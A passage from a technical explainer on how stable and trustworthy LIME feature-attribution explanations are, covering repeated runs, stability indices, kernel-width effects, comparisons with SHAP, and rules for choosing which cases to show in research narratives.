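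Patel got a steady top three using 12 features and 5,000 copies, but Zhou and colleagues, using 600 features and 1,000 copies, got lists that shared about half their entries. Even within the breast cancer data, the overlap fell from 3.7 features to 1.5 when the type of model changed. A researcher therefore can't rely on a reassuring figure from another study and has to rerun LIME on the case in question.

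### How far down the ranking holds

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured how much of a ranking a reader can rely on. They ran each explanation method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets, which gave every feature a spread of weights. They then compared the spreads of two features, p and q, with this distance:

d(p, q) = 1 − (area where the two curves overlap) / (total area that they cover)

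The distance is 0 if the two curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For the features with weights of 0.10 and 0.09, it is 0.55 with 5,000 copies and 0.99 with 125,000. A ranking is k-stable if the first k features are all at least a chosen distance apart. A narrative could then discuss the order of those k features and treat the rest as an unordered group.

LIME usually did worse than SHAP on this measure. For random forests, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's in every churn and diabetes case, 96% of the mobile phone cases and 74% of the heart disease cases. Patel likewise found that age's share of the total weight varied about five times as much between runs of LIME as between runs of KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that also uses random sampling. LIME's variation was still small, with a median of 0.4% of the total weight.

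### A procedure for checking one case

The check starts with rerunning LIME on the same instance, keeping the model, the number of copies, K and all other settings fixed and changing only the random seed, which determines which copies LIME draws. Ten runs give a rough picture. If a feature appears in all ten, its true selection rate could still be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it appears in all of 50 runs, that limit rises to 94%.

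The next step is to compare the selected features and their coefficients. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, provide one index for each. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) covers the selection:

VSI = 100 × average, over all pairs of runs, of (features that both runs selected / K)

Suppose LIME is run three times for the loan applicant. The first and third runs list job, debt and age, and the second lists job, debt and savings. The first and third runs share all three features, and the other two pairs of runs share two of the three, so the VSI is 100 × (1 + 0.67 + 0.67) / 3, or 78.

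The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) covers the size of the weights. For each run that selected a given feature, it uses a 95% confidence interval:

interval = weight ± 1.96 × standard error

agreement for a feature = pairs of runs whose intervals overlap / all pairs of runs that selected the feature

CSI = 100 × average agreement over the features

Visani and colleagues tested both indices on a model of loan repayment that used 20 features and was built from Italian lenders' data. They ran LIME ten times, with each explanation listing seven features. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. Both indices were high when the kernel width and ridge penalty were well chosen, but a poor choice made the explanations inconsistent.

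Both indices need careful interpretation. Lists of seven features picked at random from 20 would have a VSI of about 35. If every list includes all of a model's features, as can easily happen with the five-feature models in the Dublin births study, the VSI is always 100. The VSI also gives higher numbers than the Jaccard index for the same lists. For example, two lists of five features that share four score 80 on the VSI and 0.67 on the Jaccard index.

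A more serious weakness of the CSI is that wide intervals overlap easily. If the standard errors are correct and the weights vary only by chance, about 99% of pairs of intervals overlap, however noisy the weights are. The features with weights of 0.10 and 0.09 would have a CSI close to 100 even though they swap places in 24% of runs. A high CSI means that the weights vary no more than their standard errors predict, which may still be too much variation to support the story a researcher wants to tell.

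It is therefore better to report, alongside the indices, each feature's average weight, the standard deviation of that weight over the runs, and the number of runs that selected the feature. For example, low debt might have an average weight of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and appear in all 50 runs, while savings appears in 31. A narrative that depends on the order of the features should also include the share of runs with that order. The average rank correlation over all pairs of runs is one way to summarize agreement on the whole ranking, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses it for images.

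Averaging the extra runs also improves the estimate. If every run keeps the same features, the average of 25 runs of 5,000 copies is about as precise as one run of 125,000. Patel also used the variation between runs to judge the effect of other changes. Replacing exact ages with age groups changed LIME's weight for age in all six versions of the test, but in only two of them by more than simply rerunning LIME did. Similarly, if two patients' weights differ by less than the weights from two runs for one patient, the difference gives no basis for contrasting the patients in a case narrative.

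### Fixed seeds and larger samples

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to get the same list twice, and it is good practice because other researchers can then reproduce the published result exactly. But it only repeats one draw, so if that draw is among the 24% that put the weaker feature first, every rerun repeats the mistake and nothing in the output reveals it. Fixing the seed also allows a researcher to try several seeds and keep the list that makes the best story. Patel shows a sound use for shared seeds, which is to give two versions of an input the same draws so that chance does not obscure the comparison, and to measure the variation between seeds separately.

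Drawing more copies reduces the variation rather than hiding it, but takes longer. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a large image classifier. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of copies, so an application that needed an answer within 20 seconds could use only about 100. Three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations. With tabular data and a fast model, 100,000 copies may be practical.

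S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, decides how many copies to draw. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and tests whether their order would probably hold in a fresh sample. If the test is inconclusive, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again:

new number of copies = old number × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here Z_α is the score needed to pass the test, 1.645 at the 5% level, and Z_p is the score for the two candidates. Z_p is the gap between them divided by √2 times the gap's standard error. The √2 accounts for the fresh sample having errors of its own. For the weights of 0.10 and 0.09, Z_p is 0.5 and the new sample needs about 54,000 copies, which is enough to bring the swap rate down to 1%.

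On the single breast cancer case, with a limit of 10,000 copies, S-LIME raised the Jaccard index to 1.0 for the top four features and 0.85 for all five. The two candidates for fifth place had nearly equal effects. If two features matter equally, no sample size can determine which ranks higher, so S-LIME needs a limit to stop it from running indefinitely. A narrative should then describe the two features as equally important.

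### Real neighbours and prior knowledge

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the random draw by fitting the linear model to real training records. It groups the records into clusters and uses the cluster that contains the instance's nearest neighbour. In ten runs on one case from each of three medical datasets, DLIME's feature lists never differed, while LIME's had average Jaccard distances (1 minus the Jaccard index) of 9% to 58%. The distances were larger for neural networks than for random forests.

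Any procedure without randomness would get the same perfect score as DLIME. It matters more whether the cluster is a good substitute for LIME's copies. Zafar and Khan used two clusters for every dataset, so the "neighbourhood" held half of the training records on average. Their hepatitis data had 80 usable records, 64 of them for training, which left about 32 per cluster to fit a model with up to 20 features. They acknowledge that a small dataset can make the clusters worse and the local predictions less accurate. DLIME also needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

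Bayesian versions combine the new copies with an earlier estimate, called a prior. In the simplest case, with one feature and equally weighted copies, Zhao and colleagues give BayLIME's weight as

λ / (λ + αwn) × prior estimate + αwn / (λ + αwn) × estimate from the new copies

where n is the number of copies, w their proximity weight, α the precision of the model's answers around the line, and λ the confidence in the prior, counted as if it were a number of earlier copies. The prior might come from explanations of similar cases or from another explanation method. It doesn't change from run to run, so the more it counts, the less the final weight varies.

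The benefit depends on the prior. Suppose the prior counts for half of each combined weight. If it gives the correct weights of 0.10 and 0.09, the swap rate falls from 24% to 8%, the same improvement as using four times as many copies. A prior of zero for both features would halve the gap along with the noise and leave the swap rate at 24%. If the prior wrongly gives 0.09 and 0.12, the combined weights average about 0.095 and 0.105, and the wrong feature ranks higher in 92% of runs, making the explanation more stable but less accurate.

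*Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) describes BayesLIME, a different method with a similar name, which estimates the uncertainty of each weight and uses it to choose which copies to send to the model next. This suits case narratives well because the write-up can report the method's error margin.

### Stable explanations that are still wrong

Rerunning LIME shows how close one run's weights are to the values they would approach with unlimited copies, but not whether those values describe the model well. In the f(x) = x example, where the quartiles gave a case at 0.49 a misleading weight of −0.17, more copies would bring every run closer to −0.17, and both stability indices would be excellent. Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME's explanations can be consistent from run to run and still describe the model poorly.

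Researchers therefore need to measure local fidelity separately. Patel's runs agreed on the top three features, but the median surrogate reproduced only about 55% of the variation in the model's answers. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene's *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* reports both fidelity and agreement between runs for models that detect network attacks, using 30 runs per setting and 5,000 copies. With bell-curve sampling, LIME's usual linear surrogate had an R² of only 0.047 for one of the models. Replacing it with a decision tree raised R² to about 1, but a close fit did not guarantee a stable list of features. With a decision tree, the top ten features for another model had a Jaccard index of only 0.71 between runs.

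Zhang and colleagues' artificial data shows how LIME can keep choosing the wrong features. Their rules sorted the cases into six groups using three features, then decided each case's label using three features specific to its group. In three of the groups, LIME mostly selected the sorting features instead of those that decided the label. If the random forest had learned the rules, these selections misrepresented how it classified those cases, and drawing more copies from the same wide area would only have made the error more consistent.

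## Checking other settings and similar cases

Drawing more copies removes the chance differences between runs, but the explanation still depends on the user's settings, mainly the kernel width and the way LIME alters the instance. It also depends on the exact values in the record, and a trivial change to one measurement can produce a quite different list.

### A sign that depends on the kernel width

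In an invented example, a bank's model gives a 0.5 probability of repayment to an applicant who has a second job (feature 1) and a mortgage (feature 2). Its outputs for the four possible combinations are:

| Second job | Mortgage | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

For applicants with a mortgage, a second job raises the prediction by 0.10. For applicants without one, it lowers the prediction by 0.40. As in the earlier loan example, LIME averages the two effects into one weight, and the mix depends on the kernel width. Let q be the factor by which each removed feature shrinks a copy's proximity weight, which is exp(−1/σ²) for a kernel of width σ. Then

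weight of second job = (0.10 − 0.40q) / (1 + q)

With a very narrow kernel, q is close to 0. When all copies count equally, q is 1.

| Kernel width | Weight of second job | Weight of mortgage | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | +0.10 | +0.30 | close to 1 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 | +0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | +0.03 | +0.23 | 0.63 |
| 1 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.08 | 0.25 |
| All copies equal | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0.29 |

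The sign changes at a width of about 0.85. By a width of 2, the second job also has a larger weight than the mortgage. The calculation involves no random draws, so rerunning LIME would not reveal the problem.

The most local weight, +0.10, correctly measures how the prediction for this applicant would change if the second job were removed and the mortgage kept. But someone who reads that the second job "raised the score" will probably assume that the model treats second jobs this way in general, and for applicants without a mortgage a second job lowers the score by four times as much. The −0.15 is a fair average of the two effects, but half of the copies behind it have no mortgage and so are unlike this applicant. A narrative can avoid this problem by giving both effects, one for each mortgage status.

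The same thing happens with real data. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression model on measurements of wines and ran LIME 100 times at each of several kernel widths. One of the four weights they plotted changed sign as the kernel widened. They found this worrying, since a trusting user would report a positive influence at one width and a negative one at another. They advise using a wide kernel, where the weights level off, and consider the default satisfactory. But levelling off is a weak reason to prefer a width, because the weights in the bank example also level off, at widths where the surrogate reproduces only 29% of the variation in the model's outputs.

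### Choosing the width by its fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, treat the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between fit and stability. A straight line follows a smooth curve more closely over a short stretch than a long one, so a narrow kernel gives a better fit. But it also leaves the influential copies bunched together, which makes the estimated slope imprecise, so the weights vary more between runs. They tested this on a model with a single feature, a polynomial fitted to 20 points from a wavy curve. As the kernel widened, R² fell and their index of coefficient stability rose, both with some noise.

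The user of OptiLIME sets a target R², and the method searches for the widest kernel that meets it. For the bank's applicant, a target of 0.9 leads to a width of about 0.56 and a weight of +0.08 for the second job. A target of 0.4 leads to a width of about 0.95 and a weight of about −0.03. The user still has to choose a number, and that choice can reverse the sign of the weight. A reader can interpret an R² of 0.9, though, whereas a kernel width of 0.56 means very little on its own.

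Visani and colleagues applied the method to a model of the risk of death over 20 years, built from the records of 14,407 people with 79 features each. With a target of 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to meet the target, probably because the model was less linear there, and it was less stable. A story contrasting these two people would compare slopes over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and the younger person's slope would be less certain.

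### Kernels that leave almost no copies

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to a kernel so narrow that almost all copies get negligible weight. It takes 0.25 as the default width and measures distance by the number of superpixels switched off. For a picture with 20 superpixels, switching off one reduces a copy's weight to e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. A typical copy has half of them off, which reduces its weight to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one superpixel off.

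The loss that LIME minimises is then tiny for any set of weights, so the ridge penalty, which favours small weights, dominates. LIME returns weights close to zero, and their order depends largely on which few copies fell near the original. Over 100 photographs, each from a different randomly chosen class, the top 20 superpixels had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 between runs, even with more than 2,000 copies. R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, so the surrogate was practically a constant.

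Visani and colleagues would drop the ridge penalty because it helps when data are noisy, and the model's predictions contain no noise. Tan and colleagues found that dropping the penalty improved stability only a little, but giving all copies equal weight improved it more when the kernel was narrow.

These figures depend on LIME's distance measure as well as its kernel width. With the cosine distance that the software uses for texts, and the same width of 0.25, a copy missing half its superpixels would have a weight of about 0.25 instead of 10⁻⁷⁰. A researcher who reports the kernel width therefore needs to report the distance measure too.

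A second problem is that the copies lie far from the instance. Replacing about half of a picture moves it, on average, about 70% of the distance from the original to a completely black image. Discounting distant copies with a kernel doesn't produce closer ones. Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME, samples copies closer to the instance. One version switches off superpixels less often and then counts all copies equally, which leads to the same weights as LIME in the long run. Another adds small random noise to the original, so it needs no replacement colour. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

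The switching version's result needs careful interpretation because, at a width of 0.25, its formula turns off a given superpixel only about once in nine million draws. Nearly all of 400 copies would then be the untouched photograph, and runs based on identical copies are bound to agree. The noise version does not have this problem, so its better R² is more convincing evidence.

### Copies unlike any real case

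LIME's copies can also be unlike anything in the data. In tables, this happens because LIME changes correlated columns separately. Suppose two yes/no features are each true for half of the patients and agree in 95% of them, as a diagnosis and its usual prescription might. When LIME draws the two independently, they disagree in half of the copies, compared with 5% of patients. Half of the evidence for the explanation then comes from mismatched cases, and the model had few examples of such patients to learn from.

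Deleting words from a text has a similar effect. Removing "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, and removing a third of the words at random leaves text that nobody would write. A classifier trained on whole messages still returns a probability for these fragments.

In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared LIME's copies of each of 717 newsgroup messages with the most similar messages in the training data. They used a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They call a difference in the inputs "data shift" and a difference in the model's predictions "label shift".

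| Sample size | Messages with data shift | Messages with label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% |

For 188 photographs, they detected both shifts every time with samples of 50 or more. They describe the surrogates' fidelity on the newsgroup messages as not much better than random.

The percentages overstate the problem somewhat. Larger samples let the test detect smaller differences, so a rate of 100% does not mean the differences are large. For the photographs, the comparison group was a random set of images from the same predicted class, and altered versions of one photograph would differ from those under any method. LIME also needs some label shift to learn anything. Rahnama and Boström found that larger shifts went with lower fidelity only in certain cases.

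Whether LIME's unrealistic copies matter depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Patel cites earlier work that distinguishes explanations "true to the model" from explanations "true to the data". An engineer who wants to know how the function behaves can learn from any input, even an impossible one. A clinician wants to know what drives predictions for real patients, so the model's behaviour on impossible patients is irrelevant and can even be deceptive. A developer could build a model that discriminates on real records but not on inputs that look like LIME's copies, and Patel notes that researchers have used this method to hide bias from both LIME and SHAP.

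### Nearly identical inputs

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They searched the neighbourhood of each instance x for the input x′ with the largest value of

(difference between the explanations of x and x′) / (difference between x and x′)

For a linear classifier, LIME and SHAP gave consistent explanations. For a neural network on the same kind of artificial data, the explanations of some neighbouring points differed considerably. Two almost indistinguishable records from a housing dataset also had clearly different explanations. Adding faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's probabilities, but in some cases it changed LIME's explanation dramatically.

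For LIME, this measure combines sensitivity to changes in the input with chance variation between runs. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.01 through chance alone, then dividing by a distance of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.5, even if the explanations would be identical with unlimited copies. Searching for the largest ratio also favours draws in which chance made the explanations differ most. But explanations can also vary without random sampling. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested saliency maps, which use the model's gradients and involve no random copies. The maps were remarkably different for two photographs of a dog that look the same to a human and had predicted probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307.

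With tabular data, an explanation can also change when a value crosses a quartile boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this could account for some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

*Locally Invariant Explanations*, by Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, proposes LINEX, a later method that tries to make explanations agree across a neighbourhood. LINEX resamples the copies into two sets and in effect fits a line to each. It sets a feature's weight to zero if the two coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise keeps the smaller one. On a dataset of iris flowers, the average gap between a flower's weights and those of its neighbours fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044 with LINEX, with about the same fidelity. On medical spending data, LIME's signs were already consistent, and the gap only fell from 0.005 to 0.003.

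Dhurandhar and colleagues also used LINEX to explain a financial institution's fraud model. The institution's experts found the explanations sensible for 913 of 1,000 invoices. LIME had often given one feature, a country score where low values mean high risk, the opposite sign from what the experts expected. This is evidence that LINEX's explanations match experts' expectations, but only indirect evidence that they describe the model. A weight of zero can also mislead, because readers will assume the feature had no effect on the model's output, when it may have strong effects in opposite directions on either side of the case.

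SHAP is also sensitive to the input. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of between three and ten age groups. With three groups, this shifted each person's age by an average of 6.4 years, up or down. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the grouping, the predicted class stayed the same but SHAP's value for age changed by an unusually large amount compared with reruns. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so a statement about which features mattered most would usually still have held after the rounding, but a statement about how much age mattered often would not.

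### Models that change abruptly

Accurate explanations of similar cases can differ. *ExSum* (2022), a paper on drawing general conclusions from local explanations, gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above 3. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. If it does, the explanations of the two predictions should differ, and a method that made them alike would misdescribe the model.

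Theoretical results support part of this reply. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, show that models whose predictions vary smoothly lend themselves to explanations that vary smoothly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a limit on how fast explanations can change under a continuous version of LIME:

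change in explanation ≤ (steepest slope of the model / 2σ) × change in input

Here σ is the spread of the perturbations. Doubling the model's steepest slope or halving σ doubles the limit, so the sensitivity comes partly from the model and partly from the settings.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this question and thought the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone hoping to learn about the underlying phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently for similar inputs. Case narratives usually have the second purpose, so an accurate explanation of an erratic prediction can still make a poor narrative.

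A researcher can find out why two neighbours have different LIME lists by making the same changes to both records and comparing how the model's predictions change. Equal original predictions are not enough, because a tree can reach the same probability by two different paths. But if both predictions change in the same way when blood pressure, age and other features are changed, the difference between the lists comes from LIME or its settings. If the predictions change differently, the lists should differ too, and the narrative should mention that the case lies close to a point where the model's behaviour changes.

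### Four checks before using a case

Once repeated runs agree, the easiest check is local fit. The researcher reports the surrogate's R² and compares the surrogate's prediction for the instance with the model's. For the bank's applicant, when all copies are weighted equally, the surrogate gives 0.375 and the model 0.5, a large gap for a method meant to explain that one prediction. R² has no accepted minimum, though Visani and colleagues regarded 0.9 as reasonable. A good fit is necessary but not sufficient. In Patel's experiment, LIME's weights changed between versions of the input while its R² stayed almost constant.

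The next step is to explain the same instance at several kernel widths. Zhao and colleagues write that there is no effective way to find the best width, but that a few trials are enough to find a range outside which the width is clearly too large or too small. Half the default, the default and twice the default are reasonable widths to start with, using more perturbed copies of the instance at the narrow end. If a feature's weight has the same sign at every width, the narrative can state the direction of its effect. A feature whose weight changes sign probably interacts with another feature, and that interaction may be the more interesting finding.

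The next check is to compare the explanation with those for three to five similar cases, which are enough to reveal a gross problem. Real records are better than invented ones because they avoid impossible combinations of values. It also helps to change one measurement by roughly its measurement error. In the Dublin births study, this would have meant recomputing the explanation with a value of 66 for the woman whose fetus was at the 67th centile for head circumference.

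The last check is to compare LIME with a second method, usually SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, treats agreement as stronger evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the learned relationship is correct or causal. But KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear model to altered copies of the case, and in their usual forms both ignore correlations between features, so they can agree because they share this fault.

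### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are different quantities. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, in 86% of the responses participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know what to do.

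Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions about what a missing feature is and what to compare the instance with. In the bank example, if the comparison is an applicant with neither a second job nor a mortgage, SHAP gives −0.15 to the job and +0.05 to the mortgage, the same as LIME with equal weights. A narrow-kernel LIME gives +0.10 and +0.30. By Krishna and colleagues' measures, the two explanations share the same top two features but agree on only one of the two signs and on neither rank. If the comparison is instead an applicant with a mortgage and no second job, SHAP gives the job +0.10, so SHAP's sign depends on the reference case, just as LIME's depends on the kernel width.

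A disagreement between the two methods is worth investigating only after the researcher has confirmed that both explain the same class on the same scale, and has matched the comparison cases as far as possible. If the disagreement persists, *XALIGN* suggests several likely causes, including interactions between features, sparse data and a curved decision boundary. Each is a reason for caution about the case, even if one method's list of features looks more sensible. The narrative can keep the features and directions on which the methods agree and should report the others as unresolved.

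Even when a broader claim fails, a direct query to the model can often support a narrower one. The bank can enter the applicant's record without the second job and see the prediction fall from 0.5 to 0.4. This result doesn't depend on a kernel or a surrogate, so it holds regardless of the LIME and SHAP results.

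## Choosing which cases to show

For a model tested on several hundred people, LIME gives several hundred explanations, and a paper usually prints two or three. Even if the printed ones pass every check on stability and fit, what a reader can learn from them depends on how the researcher chose them.

### Hand-picked cases

The easiest way to choose cases is to look through the explanations and keep the ones that read well. A hand-picked case can prove that something happens at least once, which is sometimes enough. For example, one newsgroup message raised the suspicion that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". But hand-picked cases are very weak evidence that a model or an explanation method generally works.

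Suppose that explanations look sensible in 90% of cases if the method is good and in 20% if it is poor. Two cases drawn at random would both look sensible 81% of the time with the good method and 4% of the time with the poor one, so two sensible cases are strong evidence that the method is good. Now suppose the researcher reads 20 explanations and prints the best two. Both would almost always look sensible with the good method, but they would also look sensible 93% of the time with the poor one. The reader therefore learns almost nothing from them about whether the method is good.

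Leaving out odd-looking cases removes useful information. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, point out that an unreasonable explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and a reader would want to know about either. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, add that a system's developers are especially prone to confirmation bias when they judge its explanations. In most papers, the developers also choose the cases.

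Even researchers who invent explanation methods have often relied on a few examples. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the field where people would use the explanations. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell from 2016 onwards, while the share with user studies stayed around 20%.

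The newer counts measure slightly different things. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* covers papers that apply existing methods. Of these, 20% relied on anecdotal evidence, nearly half of those with any evaluation, while about 19% used quantitative metrics and 8% asked domain experts. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model and 11% included user studies. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample of 25. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, 23.5% of whom had either not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found evidence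 from human evaluation in only 0.7% of papers, but it started from a keyword search, which would miss studies described in other words.

The venues and definitions differ, so these figures do not form a trend. The newer conference counts do not show how many papers relied on examples alone, so it is unclear whether the decline that Nauta and colleagues found has continued.

### What each rule allows a writer to say

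A selection rule that the researcher fixes before reading the explanations removes most of the room for cherry-picking. Different rules support different statements, however.

| How the researcher chose the cases | What the writer can say | What the cases may hide |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | This can happen | How often it happens |
| At random | These are ordinary cases from the pool | Rare faults |
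| Typical on some measure | This case is in the middle on that measure | The spread around it |
| Borderline | This is what tips a close decision | How the model treats clear cases |
| Wrongly predicted | This is what the model relied on when it failed | How often it succeeds |
| For coverage | These features matter somewhere in the pool | How many people resemble each case |

Of these rules, only random selection lets readers estimate how common something is, and a good estimate requires far more than two or three cases. A fault that affects one prediction in 50 would be absent from a random set of six cases 89% of the time.

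A case can be typical by one measure and unusual by another. A patient whose predicted risk is exactly in the middle may be unusual in age, weight and every blood test if the effects of these features on the prediction cancel out. Borderline cases are useful for showing how a small effect can decide a classification. If a model classifies everyone above a risk of 0.16 as ill, then for a patient at 0.17, removing the contribution of any feature that adds more than 0.01 would reverse the classification, even if that feature is near the bottom of the LIME list. Removing such a small contribution would not change the decision for a patient at 0.60. A writer who presents the LIME list for a borderline patient should therefore say how close the prediction was to the threshold.

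The cases shown should include errors because so many case narratives leave them out. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* gives finding the reasons behind false positives as an example use of local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately included two misclassified photographs among the ten they showed in their husky and wolf experiment. But showing only errors would misrepresent how good a model is, as would showing only successes.

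Showing only clear cases also biases readers, who will think the model's predictions are better supported than they usually are. When a model is very confident, most of the important features usually push in the same direction, so the explanation reads as a coherent argument. Nearer the threshold, the features conflict and the explanation is less coherent.

### The case nearest the median

*Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction*, the October 2026 study that used LIME for individual observations, is unusual in stating a rule for choosing cases. For each disease, it split the correctly classified test cases by true class, ill or healthy, and chose the person in each class whose calibrated probability was closest to the class median. The stated purpose was to avoid showing only "unusually confident or visually striking examples", and the rule does this.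 It also stops researchers from searching the explanations for a good story, because the choice depends on the probability and not on the LIME weights.

What the rule omits is easiest to see in the heart disease data. The test set had 678 people, and the results at the chosen threshold were:

| | Model predicted disease | Model predicted no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Has heart disease | 70 | 33 |
| No heart disease | 183 | 392 |

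None of the model's 216 errors could be chosen as an example. Of the 253 people the model flagged, 183 did not have the disease, so most of its alarms were false. Yet the published example of a flagged patient had to come from the 70 who did have it. Even a fully accurate explanation of why the model flagged this patient might therefore lead a reader to trust the model's alarms far too much.

Restricting the pool to correct cases can also shift the median. The 33 missed patients with heart disease all had predicted risks below the threshold. Without them, the median predicted risk of the remaining 70 is higher than the risk predicted for about two-thirds of everyone with heart disease. Among healthy people, the median correct case has a lower predicted risk than about two-thirds of the class. Both "typical" cases therefore look clearer than typical members of their class. Taking the median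 over the whole class, including errors, would avoid this, and the study's wording fits either method.

Small classes are also a problem. In the lung cancer test set, the representative healthy person was the middle case of only eight people without cancer.

The study acknowledges that its examples cannot establish whether explanations are stable across all individuals. The examples could easily have been made more informative by drawing one case at random from each of the four cells in the table and printing the cell counts next to the stories. Readers would then have seen that the false alarm being explained was one of 183.

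### How SP-LIME chooses

Ribeiro and colleagues designed submodular pick (SP-LIME) for a reader willing to look at no more than B explanations. The aim is to show as many of the important features as possible without repetition.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every instance in the pool and collects the absolute weights in a matrix W, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of instance i, and is zero if the feature is not in the list. For text, the overall importance of a feature is the square root of its column sum:

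Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The square root limits the dominance of common features. A feature that appears with the same weight in 100 times as many explanations is only ten times as important.

The coverage of a set of instances V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[some instance i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0] × Iⱼ

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so each feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it.

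In an invented example, a bank has explained its model's predictions for five loan applicants, with two features per explanation:

| Applicant | Job | Debt | Savings | Age | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Column sum | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
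| Importance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the bank wants to show two applicants, SP-LIME first picks the one whose explanation covers the features with the highest total importance. A and B tie at 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, ahead of C (1.5), D (1.3) and E (0.8). Suppose it picks A. It then calculates how much each of the others would add. B would add nothing, because job and debt are already covered. C would add 0.6 for savings, D 0.5 for age, and E 0.8 for savings and region. SP-LIME therefore picks E, and the pair has a coverage of 2.5 out of a possible 3.0.

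This step-by-step method is called greedy selection. Here it missed the best pair, C and D, which together cover everything except region, for a total of 2.8. Checking every combination would find that pair, but this is practical only for a small pool. There are about 130 trillion ways to choose six people from the 678 in the heart disease test set.

Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that the more instances the set already contains, the less a new one can add. At any point, adding all B members of the best possible set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/B of that gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the best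 coverage, and (1 − 1/B)ᴮ is always below 1/e, or about 37%. For two choices, the guarantee is 75%, and greedy selection reached 2.5/2.8, or 89%, in the example.

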